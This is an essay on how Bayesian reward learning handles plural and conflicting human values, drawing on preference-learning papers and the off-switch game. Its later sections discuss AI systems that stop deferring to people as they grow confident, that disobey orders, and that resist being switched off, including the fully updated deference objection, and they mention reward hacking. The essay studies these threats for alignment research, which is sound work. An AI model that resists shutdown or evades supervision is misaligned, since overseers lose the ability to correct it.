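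Rawls's theory of justice relies on convergence. He supposed that people would all choose the same principles for their society if they chose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Sen objects that the veil removes self-interest but not every reason for disagreement. Two impartial people could value both economic equality and personal liberty but weigh them differently. Sen also quotes Rawls's later acknowledgement that "the balance of reasons itself rests on judgment".

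People's values may converge only partly. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both called for an end to slavery, but Sen imagines that Smith would then have wanted a larger role for markets than Wollstonecraft. Their agreement would remove any value function that permits slavery from the set, but it would not decide between their other ideals. Nobody can complete the idealised process, so neither side can prove which values would remain. If people did converge completely, the reason for reducing the set to one member would be the arguments that persuaded them, not the number of people in the sample.

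Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem seems to give a stronger reason to expect agreement. Suppose two people start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule on different evidence. Aumann proved that if their probabilities for some proposition then become common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

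For example, Ann and Ben both start by giving a new medicine a 50% chance of working. Ann's evidence raises her probability to 75%, while Ben's lowers his to 40%. If their evidence is independent, given whether the medicine works, each can infer the strength of the other's evidence from the other's new probability alone. Multiplying Ann's odds of 3 to 1 by Ben's odds of 2 to 3 gives 2 to 1, so both end up at about 67%. If values worked like this, lasting disagreement between honest people who shared their opinions would mean somebody had made a mistake.

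The theorem assumes a common prior about one shared proposition. In the shared bedroom, "I want the window open" is a different proposition for each person. They can agree about what each wants and still disagree about whether the window should be open. A realist could suggest a shared proposition, such as "it is better all things considered to open the window", but Bayes' rule does not require both people to start with the same prior for it. The theorem is also compatible with plural values, since two people with a common prior about whether both preferences are legitimate could come to agree that they are.

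### What "fixed" means

If extra choices only make the estimated shares of people more accurate, they should not change which value functions are admissible. The admissible set may still change for other reasons.

A set of admissible values can lose a member when a factual error is corrected. If the minority in the 60/40 population prefers B only because it wrongly believes that A is dangerous, correcting that belief may remove the case for a gap of −2. Moral argument can also remove a member, as it did for values that permitted slavery. People's values can change without any new facts, too. Wang agrees with Chang that someone facing a hard choice can often form a preference where they had none by deliberating.

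In *Hard Choices*, Levi argues that people can often reduce conflicts of value but cannot always eliminate them. The book's last chapter, *Conflict and Inquiry* (1986), takes up the philosopher John Dewey's idea that such conflicts prompt people to revise their commitments. Commitments that worked well together for years may clash in an unexpected situation, and people can then revise them to deal with the clash without adopting a single standard for everything. Similarly, in Levi's account of George and Tony, the two men begin with a set wide enough to include both their views, at least for the sake of argument, and further inquiry may narrow it.

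A larger sample can also indirectly enlarge the set. If 1% of people hold a view that the researchers have never considered, a random sample of 100 people will miss it 37% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include someone who holds it. The researchers can then ask for that person's reasons and admit the view if the reasons show that it is legitimate.

People can be uncertain about which value functions are admissible. *Moral Struggle* (1986), the opening chapter of Levi's book, compares knowledge of good and evil to scientific knowledge, which is incomplete and open to revision. Someone might think there is a 70% chance that both +2 and −2 are admissible and a 30% chance that only +2 is. Better arguments might make this person almost certain that both are. Their uncertainty about the set would nearly disappear, but the set would still have two members. Different arguments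 could have convinced them almost completely that only +2 is admissible.

Freezing the set permanently would be a different mistake. Spizzirri argues that the danger in specifying values comes from closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to what happens when people use it. For example, "transparency" might at first mean that an AI system gives clear explanations. If the system learns to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, clarity and faithfulness become separate standards. People would then have to decide whether to admit one or both. A larger sample of their earlier choices could not settle this, because they never had to distinguish the two when making those choices.

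## Can Bayesian learning represent plural values without erasing them?

Bayesian learning can preserve disagreement between people if the unknown to be inferred is the whole population distribution of values. The posterior still narrows, but around a distribution that stays spread out. This is the strongest reply to the contrast between reward posteriors and plural values, because plurality can survive even when the consistency theorems hold. The approach does not cover a person who is torn between two standards, which requires a different kind of model.

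### A posterior over populations

A two-level, or hierarchical, model generates choices in two steps. It first draws a reward function rᵢ for each person i from G, the population distribution of values. Person i then chooses between A and B according to the Bradley–Terry model, with probabilities that depend on the difference rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B).

The learner starts with a prior over G and updates it on everyone's choices. If Dᵢ stands for person i's choices, then

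p(G | D) ∝ p(G) ∏ᵢ ∫ p(Dᵢ | r) dG(r).

The integral averages over the reward functions that person i might have, because the learner never observes rᵢ itself.

Each sample from this posterior describes an entire population. In the 60/40 example, one sample might put 57% of people at a gap of +2 and another 63%, but both contain the two groups. The variation between samples is epistemic spread, and the variation within each sample is disagreement.

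Suppose the data include each person's group. Leaving the prior aside, the posterior standard deviation of the majority's share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 0.049 with 100 people and 0.0049 with 10,000. The standard deviation of reward gaps across people is 1.96 in both cases. The predictive variance for a new person's gap is about 3.84 in both cases. Uncertainty about the shares accounts for 1% of that variance with 100 people and 0.01% with 10,000, and disagreement among people accounts for the rest.

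So the reply succeeds for disagreement between people, and it is consistent with the original contrast. The posterior over G still settles on one answer, but the learner preserves the disagreement by treating it as part of that answer.

The reply also holds only if the data identify G and the learner's family of distributions includes the true G. Anonymous choices between two options generally do not identify G. To see why the family matters, suppose the learner assumes that gaps follow a bell curve. Even with everyone's exact gap, it would settle on a curve with the correct mean of 0.4 and the correct standard deviation of 1.96, but that curve implies that 38% of people have a gap between −1 and 1, when nobody does. A two-level model can therefore estimate the amount of disagreement correctly and still represent two separate camps as a single group with many moderates.

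### More people and more answers

Asking the same people more questions provides a different kind of data than asking more people. The table shows how precisely a learner can estimate the majority's share if it knows that every person's gap is either +2 or −2 but has to infer which gap each person has.

| Data | Total answers | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one answer each | 100 | 0.065 |
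| 100 people, 100 answers each | 10,000 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 people, one answer each | 10,000 | 0.0065 |

With a hundred answers from each person, the learner can tell almost perfectly which group that person is in. But it learns nothing about people outside the sample, so the standard deviation of its estimate of the majority's share never falls below 0.049. Asking 10,000 people once gives a far better estimate of the share but leaves the learner unsure about every individual, since someone who chose A has a 92% chance of being in the majority and someone who chose B has a 17% chance. The larger sample is therefore more useful to a pollster, but a personal assistant needs more answers from its own user.

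The last row depends on the learner being given the two gaps in advance. If it had to estimate them too, single answers would not be enough, because the same answers could arise if everyone had a gap of 0.31.

### A hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built a reward model that gives each user a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers representing what makes that user's preferences differ from other people's. The reward function r(s, z) takes a response s and the user's z, so the same response can get different rewards for different users.

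Training needs several choices from each annotator. An encoder network reads some of a user's choices and outputs a bell curve q over z. The reward model then takes a draw from q and predicts another choice by the same user. Both networks learn by maximising

E_q[log p(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z)),

where y is the choice to predict and p(z) is the prior. This is the usual variational objective, applied to each user's z instead of to the whole reward function. When a new user arrives, the encoder infers z from a few answers, and nobody has to retrain the model.

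The width of q represents ignorance about one user, while the distance between different users' curves represents disagreement. However, the method learns a single setting of the reward model's weights, which amounts to a single estimate of G. It is Bayesian about each user but not about the population, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether it has found every kind of user.

The learned rewards also had very different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This is a Borda count within one user, so it does not mix people's preferences as the pooled version does. It puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1, but that shared scale is only a convention, and a user who barely cares about the answer gets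 the same range as one who cares a great deal.

In a simulated maze, different users wanted a robot to go to different goals. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences, and a robot trained on it went to a wrong goal. When the reward model included the hidden variable, the robot usually reached the goal its user wanted. Choosing the most informative questions let it do equally well with half as many answers.

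Poddar and colleagues also tested language reward models. In one dataset, two users ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed about the middle two. In others, each simulated user judged responses from UltraFeedback by one attribute, such as honesty or helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Test | Bradley–Terry model | Distributional preference learning | Hidden variable for each user |
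|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, contested pairs only (GPT-2) | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two UltraFeedback users (GPT-2) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Two UltraFeedback users (Llama 2, 7B) | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Four UltraFeedback users (GPT-2) | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The scores in the middle columns are low largely because Poddar and colleagues kept only those UltraFeedback pairs on which the users disagreed. With two users, any model that ignores who is asking will therefore be right for one and wrong for the other. The last column is more informative. Accuracy there fell from 75% to 61% as the number of users rose from two to four. All the users were synthetic, because Poddar and colleagues could find no large dataset of real people with diverse preferences. They also assumed that a new user would answer questions from a fixed list.

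In another test, they reversed some of the answers that the encoder read. The method still beat the alternatives with 25% of the answers reversed, but with 50% reversed it did no better than an ordinary reward model, because the answers then carried no information about the user. A conflicted person who picks at random whenever an interface forces a choice would give the encoder much the same data, and would probably get the reward function of an average user.

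### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without information about who made each choice. They use an ensemble of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, the ensemble's vote for y is

p̂(x, y, y′) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y) > rⱼ(x, y′)],

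where the bracket counts 1 if member j gives y the higher reward and 0 otherwise. Let p* be the true share of annotators who prefer y. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs is at most ε.

If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, a single reward function that ranks A first has a squared error of 0.16 in predicting the share who prefer A. A mixture of two reward functions, one favoring A with weight 0.6 and one favoring B with weight 0.4, has an error of 0.

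The main theorem guarantees that an ε-calibrated ensemble exists with a number of members proportional to 1/ε, no matter how many annotators there are. A simple version of the argument is to draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. For each pair, the expected squared error is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so at least one such draw must have a squared error, averaged over pairs, no higher than 1/(4k). With 25 members, ε is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

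The theorem does not provide a way to find the ensemble, since nobody knows the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even for a single prompt and exact shares. They therefore use a heuristic that adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response, instead of the majority's choice.
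2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote from the annotators' share.
3. Train a new model on these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the ensemble and adjust all the weights to reduce the error.

In the 60/40 case, the first model ranks A above B, so the ensemble's vote for A is 100%, which leaves an error of −40 points. A second model fits that error best by ranking B above A. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 then removes the error. Unlike in an ordinary ensemble, the models disagree because the annotators' votes were split.

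Halpern and colleagues trained eight-member ensembles, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, one of them annotated by other models. They compared the ensembles with the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve by always voting for its preferred response. Two to four members were often enough to beat this limit on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. The limit is not demanding, though, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could also beat it, for example by predicting a 60% share from a reward gap of 0.41.

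The members ranked responses differently. On MultiPref, the correlation between two members' rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings. The second member added correlated negatively with six of the other seven, as one would expect if it had learned from the first member's errors.

But a calibrated ensemble need not contain anybody's values. Halpern and colleagues say that the pairwise shares cannot reveal the true mixture, so they aim for any ensemble that matches those shares. Suppose the earlier population has a third option, C, and 60% of people rank the options A, B, C while 40% rank them C, B, A. An ensemble of five equally weighted members, one for every possible ranking except C, B, A, matches the population on all three pairs, with a vote of 60% each time. Yet no member has the minority's ranking, and 40% of members rank B first, although nobody in the population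 does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching first choices would require richer data, such as rankings.

Random inconsistency is another problem because their model assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. If everyone has a gap of 0.31 in favor of A, annotators will choose A 57.6% of the time. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would then give 42.4% of its weight to members that prefer B, although nobody does, so the method can show a minority that doesn't exist as well as miss a real one. Collecting several answers from each annotator would help to prevent this, but part of the method's appeal was that it didn't need annotators' identities.

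### When values change

Both methods estimate a population's values at one time. If those values change, old data can make the estimate precise but wrong. Suppose the majority's share is 60% in the first year and falls by one percentage point a year, and researchers survey 500 people every year for 20 years. Pooling all 10,000 responses gives an estimate of 50.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the current share is 41%. Using only the last three years gives 42%, which is much closer to the current share even though the standard deviation rises to 1.3 points.

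Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to keep up with such changes without retraining everything. The system first learns a small set of reward functions, called bases, from many people's choices. It represents each person by weights on the bases, so that person n's reward function is

Rₙ = wₙ₁V₁ + wₙ₂V₂ + … + wₙ_K V_K.

At intervals, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the bases fixed and estimates only each person's K weights, which is quick because there are so few. Some of these personal reward functions then form a jury. A language model proposes several responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. A sliding window removes jurors recruited too long ago.

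Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2,

where ω is the number of periods in the window and δ is the most that the population can move in one period. Lengthening the window increases the last term but usually reduces the sampling error, since it adds jurors. In the survey example, δ is one percentage point, so the last term is one point for a three-year window and 9.5 for a 20-year one. These match the errors above.

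The only test used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman chose by hand how much each group cared about six moral concerns, including loyalty, equality and purity. The estimated reward functions ranked pairs of new responses the same way as the true ones 86% to 91% of the time. This test gave the system the correct six bases from the start. The theorem measures values only in terms of the existing bases, so it does not count error from a new concern that no combination of them can express. If people began to care about something that had never affected earlier choices, the posterior over their weights could become narrow and still miss that concern.

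A good picture of the population also did not determine which answer to choose. On a question about gender equality, a jury drawn equally from all three centuries usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer under two voting rules and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the other two.

### Small groups and rejected values

Population shares do not measure legitimacy, so even a perfect estimate of G is not an admissible set. For example, G gives no weight to a legitimate value that nobody holds yet.

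Halpern and colleagues propose a way to remove ensemble members with extreme views. They measure how often a member disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and call it an outlier if this rate is much higher than the lowest achievable rate. They prove that outliers cannot make up much of a well-calibrated ensemble, so removing them adds only a limited error. But the measure does not distinguish dangerous views from unpopular ones. If 95% of annotators defended slavery and 5% opposed it on every question, a strict enough threshold would remove the ensemble members that opposed it. Halpern and colleagues say that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

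Small groups also have little effect on the measures of success. If 10% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every pair, an ensemble that leaves them out has a squared error of just 0.01. About 74% of randomly chosen 30-person juries will include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

The two-level model keeps such a group in G but may fail to recognise its members. Suppose 99% of people have a gap of +2 and 1% have a gap of −2. If someone from the small group chooses B once, the learner will still be 93% sure that this person prefers A. This inference is correct because most people who choose B once are members of the majority choosing inconsistently. The learner needs four more choices of B than of A to be at least 95% sure that the person belongs to the 1%. If the minority were 40% of the population, a difference of two would be enough. People with unusual values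 therefore have to provide more evidence before a personalised system will serve them properly.

### A posterior over sets

G cannot represent unresolved conflict within one person, because each draw from G is one complete reward function. Giving the person a private mixture, with a gap of +2 on some occasions and −2 on others, would describe someone who changes her mind but has a definite preference every time. The migrant choosing between security and political freedom may have no preference on any occasion. A mixture also needs weights, such as security 60% of the time, and her conflict does not determine any.

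A better approach is to treat the set itself as the unknown. Let U be the set of value functions that a person applies. The learner updates a prior over sets in the usual way:

p(U | D) ∝ p(D | U) p(U).

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to three possible sets of value functions: {+2}, {−2} and {+2, −2}. Assume that people with only one standard decline to choose 5% of the time, and people with both decline 80% of the time. If she declines once, the probability of {+2, −2} rises from 33% to 89%. If she declines again, it rises to 99%. The learner now assigns almost all its probability to one set, and that set still contains two value functions. If she had kept choosing A, almost all the probability would have gone to {+2}, so this approach does not assume that everyone is conflicted.

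Even unlimited answers of this kind would not identify every member of the set. Someone with the set {+2, +0.5, −2} and someone with {+2, −2} would both leave A and B unranked. If the person declines whenever her standards conflict, her answers can reveal which options dominate others. The learner still has to rely on its prior to distinguish among sets that imply the same dominance relations.

Researchers have computed closely related posteriors for small choice and ranking problems. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) consider a customer who may keep several laptops from a list because one is faster and another lighter. The customer rejects a laptop only if another on the list is better according to all of their utility functions. The method places a prior on each utility function and computes an approximate posterior from what the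 customer keeps and rejects.

In one simulation, Alice had two utility functions. The options 0, 0.5 and 2.36 gave her utilities of (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). She rejected 0.5, which is worse than 0 on both functions, and kept the other two. When the number of her choices rose from 50 to 150, the credible intervals around both functions narrowed. The number of functions stayed at two because Benavoli and colleagues had fixed it in advance. In a separate check, they used the data to choose the number, comparing how well models with one to four functions predicted held-out choices. The model with two functions predicted best every time.

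They also compared their method with standard ones that require Alice to pick one option over the other. On a dataset about 3D printing, their method predicted 90% of choices correctly. The standard methods predicted 73% to 74% correctly when a coin flip decided between incomparable options. However, the choices came from measurements such as strength and roughness, not from people.

Their model also does not distinguish conflicting values from ignorance. Alice might keep two laptops because she values both speed and lightness, or because she does not yet know whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work. Benavoli and colleagues use several utility functions in either case. Learning how she will use the laptop might settle the second case but not the first. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers the same kind of model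 and notes that the model works well if it has at least as many utility functions as Alice has criteria.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) combines incomparability with differences between people. Its model gives each person a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, and links everyone's orders to a shared one. It builds each partial order from several complete rankings, keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree, which is dominance again. The posterior can therefore show both that two people rank things differently and that one of them has no ranking of a particular pair. The earlier *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) also allows exact ties, and describes the Bayesian literature on learning partial orders as limited.

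These models learn from complete lists, so people cannot decline to rank two items. The simplest form of Li and colleagues' model treats a person's list as a random choice among all complete rankings that respect their partial order. If someone sometimes lists A above B and sometimes B above A, the model infers that the two are incomparable. But someone who is indifferent between them, or who ranks them carelessly, could produce the same lists. Computing the probabilities exactly is feasible only for up to about 40 items, although Li and colleagues offer a faster approximation for longer lists.

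Neither Benavoli and colleagues nor Li and colleagues train a reward model for a language model, and neither method is designed to learn which standards are legitimate. A learner could assign each standard a probability of being legitimate, but updating that probability would require a likelihood for moral arguments as well as for choices.

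## What happens to decisions if posterior samples are treated as admissible values?

If a system treats posterior samples as admissible values, it will appear to respect disagreement while it has little data, then stop doing so as data accumulate. The samples become similar because the posterior concentrates on one best-fitting reward, even if nobody's values have changed. Collecting data is therefore enough to disable a safeguard that relies on differences among the samples. It also removes a system's reason to consult people if that reason is uncertainty about a single reward function.

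### Three rules for the same samples

The ten posterior samples in the first example had gaps between A and B ranging from −1.5 to +2.6, with an average of +0.78. A learner could maximise the average reward, act only when all ten samples agree, or maximise the worst case. It would choose A under the first rule but make no choice under the second, because three samples favour B.

The worst-case rule needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every reward in one sample can change which sample looks worst. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions several ways to plan cautiously with sampled rewards, including comparing each reward with that of a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the option already in place, the worst-case rule keeps that option with these samples. The worst result of switching from B to A is −1.5, and the worst result of switching from A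 to B is −2.6.

The average, unanimity and worst-case rules give different answers only while the posterior is wide. Unless the best-fitting gap is exactly zero, nearly all of the posterior eventually lies on one side of zero, and all three rules then favour the same option.

### Unanimity without agreement

In the 60/40 population, the pooled posterior centres on a gap of 0.31. The table shows what happens to ten samples from it, ignoring the prior.

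| Comparisons | Standard deviation of the gap | One sample favours A | All ten favour A | Lowest of the ten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 75% | 6% | −0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 93.5% | 51% | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 | over 99.99% | practically 100% | +0.21 |

The two real gaps, +2 and −2, have opposite signs in every row. Suppose a developer programs a system to pause for human review whenever its ten samples don't all have the same sign. The chance of a pause is 94% after 20 comparisons, about 49% after 100, and almost zero after 1,000. The developer might conclude that the system has resolved the conflict, although 40% of people still prefer B as strongly as before.

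The worst-case rule fails in the same way. The lowest sample rises from −0.39 to +0.21, which makes A look safe, but A is still worse than B by 2 for the minority.

Drawing more samples only delays unanimity. With 1,000 samples instead of ten, unanimity is practically impossible after 100 comparisons, but its probability is 99.9% after 1,000 comparisons. With an ensemble whose spread shrinks faster than the posterior's, there may be no delay.

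An exactly even split is the exception, because the best-fitting gap is then zero. Even then, ten samples would all favour the same option in about 18% of large studies, and which option they favoured would be random.

### The reason to ask

Consulting a person seems like a better safeguard than counting samples, but its value can depend on the same spread. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a human. The robot wants to maximise her utility but does not know how much utility U its action would give her, while doing nothing gives her 0. If she always allows actions that benefit her and stops those that harm her, the advantage of deferring is

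Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the reward the robot expects if she decides, and the second is the reward it expects from following its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her, but Δ falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. They also note that a robot that cannot learn anything more about its reward can replace the distribution over rewards with its average without changing its behavior.

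Let A be the proposed action, B be doing nothing, and U be the gap between them. In the 60/40 population, the expected gain from learning the pooled gap is 0.067 after 20 comparisons, 0.006 after 100 and about 0.00000001 after 1,000. If asking takes up time worth 0.01, the learner should ask after 20 comparisons but not after 100.

These figures assume that the person never answers by mistake. A pooled learner has a further reason not to ask, because it treats all disagreement as random error. Once its posterior has settled on a gap of 0.31 for everyone, it predicts that people will reject A 42% of the time, always by mistake. A learner that models the two groups reaches the opposite conclusion. The table gives the expected result for a randomly chosen person, relative to B.

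| What the learner believes | Choose A without asking | Ask once and follow the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 60% have a gap of +2 and 40% a gap of −2 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Asking loses 0.13 for the pooled learner but gains 0.56 for the other learner, even though people in both groups answer inconsistently 12% of the time. That gain does not shrink as pooled data accumulate, because more choices by other people do not reveal which group this person belongs to. The second row assumes that the two groups' gaps are on a common scale.

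### When confidence makes a robot disobedient

It can be acceptable for a robot to ask less as it learns. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They prove that if the robot's model is right, acting on the average of its posterior does at least as well as always obeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best ones.

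The danger comes from a wrong model. When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. A pooled learner has a similar defect, since its model leaves out who is giving the order. As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues suggest checking how the robot responds to a person's first order. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always follow that order, so if it often does not, its model may be missing something.

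When a robot is more confident that an action is good, smaller communication errors are enough to make asking first not worthwhile. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) takes up an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5. Rob should stop asking if Alice's answers are misleading more than about 31% of the time with the first range, or more than about 1.2% of the time with the second.

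Rob may not ask even under a more cautious decision rule. Neth points out that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free information because the information could mislead it. Some agents that use a set of probabilities instead of a single one may also turn it down. A designer who replaces the average with a worst-case rule to make a system more careful could therefore make it less willing to consult anyone.

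### The off-switch game with learned preferences

In 2025 Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved the off-switch results again for a robot that computes a posterior over the human's utility function from a record of her choices. Their proof that the robot needs uncertainty to defer to someone who makes mistakes first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that used three different approximations of the posterior made similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none. They also prove that if communication reduces utility, a robot with no uncertainty will avoid supervision even when the human is fully rational.

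Thirty noisy choices leave a lot of uncertainty. With thousands of choices, a posterior over one identifiable utility function would approach a single estimate, and the robot would behave increasingly like the one that never deferred. The 2025 signalling paper shows that deference requires uncertainty, but it leaves repeated interactions for future work and does not show that the uncertainty will last.

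Forced choices make this worse for a person with two conflicting standards. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, she makes each choice by weighting her two standards, and the weight varies slightly from one occasion to the next. The apparent noise in her choices is proportional to how much the gap between the options differs from one standard to the other. That difference is 4 if the standards give gaps of +2 and −2, but 0 if both give +2. She therefore looks least reliable when her standards conflict, even though a confident robot should be slowest to overrule her in those cases.

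Benavoli and colleagues let the human report that two options are incomparable, and give the robot a separate payoff for each standard. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, even if the robot has no uncertainty. This is a better reason to defer than the robot's ignorance, but it is still a weak one. Suppose option A differs from the status quo by +2 on one standard and −2 on the other. If the robot acts at once, its payoff is (+2, −2). If it defers, the human keeps the status quo because A is not better by both standards, so the payoff is (0, 0). Neither payoff dominates the other, so the theorem permits the robot to defer but does not require it to.

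### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a broader objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Suppose an AI does not know which of three utility functions is correct, but believes that people do. If they try to switch it off, it has some reason to let them, because they will then pursue the correct one. But it may do better by staying on, learning all it can from observing people, and then pursuing the correct function itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help, because the AI then learns nothing by deferring and acts on the average of the remaining functions. Arbital accepts that the problem would disappear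 if learning reliably led to the right values. The danger is an AI that learns everything it can and is still wrong, like a pooled learner that becomes certain of 0.31.

### When posterior samples are the right tool

Disagreement among samples is useful when it comes from cases the data do not cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only in places without lava, so the function gives no useful guidance about lava. A robot that follows it literally might drive straight through lava.

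Their robot treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. The likelihood is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environments, and β measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same V, because the tests contain no lava. The posterior therefore narrows for dirt and grass but stays wide for lava. When the robot plans cautiously across the samples, it goes around.

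This case does not call for pluralism, because Alice holds no legitimate standard by which driving into lava is good, and she could settle the question in one sentence. If the robot treated every sample as an admissible value function, it would mistake its uncertainty about what she wants for a conflict among her values. It would leave the two routes unranked even after she answered, because her answer would not remove any of the functions.

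The same caution applies to reward models for language. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulate a choice among three options in which the worst option has the least reliable reward estimate. A policy based on the estimates alone had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Taking each estimate's variance into account as well reduced that chance to 0.15%.

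In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for the aesthetic value of a text, wider if people were likely to disagree. They then converted the width of the range into a variance and treated it as uncertainty about an estimate. A text with a range of 20 to 80 gets a standard deviation of 17, and one with a range of 45 to 55 gets 3, though both have a midpoint of 50. The training method holds the language model closer to its original behaviour on the text with the wider range. That is sensible if the score is unreliable. But if half the readers love the text and half hate it, the score may be reliable, and it would be better to find out which kind of reader is asking.

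*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also reduces rewards where annotators disagree, on the assumption that disagreement indicates error in the reward. It reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents in which an agent exploited a faulty reward. But its experiments used synthetic annotators, so the result does not show how the method would treat people who disagree for good reasons.

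### A rule that keeps both layers

A decision rule can use posterior samples for ignorance and an admissible set for conflict. It has two steps:

1. Ask whether any data the learner could obtain would improve its decision by more than they cost. If so, get the data, and avoid actions that are hard to undo in the meantime.
2. Otherwise, ask whether the admissible values still conflict. If one option dominates, choose it. If none does, leave the options unranked and pass the choice to the person it affects, or to a procedure that the people affected have accepted.

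"Data" in the first step includes more than extra choices of the same kind. For the robot near the lava, the useful data are Alice's answer to a question she has not yet considered. For a chatbot serving the 60/40 population, a single answer from the current user would be much more useful than another thousand anonymous choices, which would add almost nothing.

If the learner remains uncertain because nobody is available to ask, it can average over its posterior samples or plan for the worst case, but it should do this separately for each admissible value function. Suppose it estimates that A beats B by about 2 on security and loses by about 2 on freedom, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. Averaging the samples for each value function separately gives about +2 and −2, so the conflict remains. Averaging across both value functions would give about 0 and make A and B look equally good.

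The second step matters for the couple who disagree about the bedroom window and for the migrant choosing between security and political freedom. The couple could alternate nights. The migrant should make her own choice. A learner with a posterior over sets can keep both of her standards while becoming more certain that she holds them. The learner should not record the outcome in either case as evidence that one standard was correct.

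### What it costs to leave options unranked

The rule can leave many options unranked. If two standards are independent and each is equally likely to favour either option, they agree on half of all pairs. Five standards all agree on 6% of pairs, and ten on only 0.2%. Real standards usually overlap much more, since almost any legitimate one counts driving into lava as bad. But adding a standard can remove rankings and never creates new ones, so a developer needs a good reason to include each one.

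Asking people also takes their time. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often when it has to learn several utility functions, because they are harder to estimate than one. In simulations of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A designer should therefore not exaggerate a system's uncertainty to make it respect plural values.

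An agent can also do badly by treating unranked options as interchangeable. Suppose A⁺ is slightly better than A by every standard, but neither is ranked against B. The agent could swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, and end up worse off by every standard. It can prevent this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing to swap for anything that is worse than one of them by every standard.

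Benavoli and colleagues say that their robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, which keeps the status quo. If the system makes no choice while the bedroom window is open, the window stays open, and the same person gets their way every night. An agreed procedure, such as alternating nights, prevents this without ranking one person's preference above the other's.
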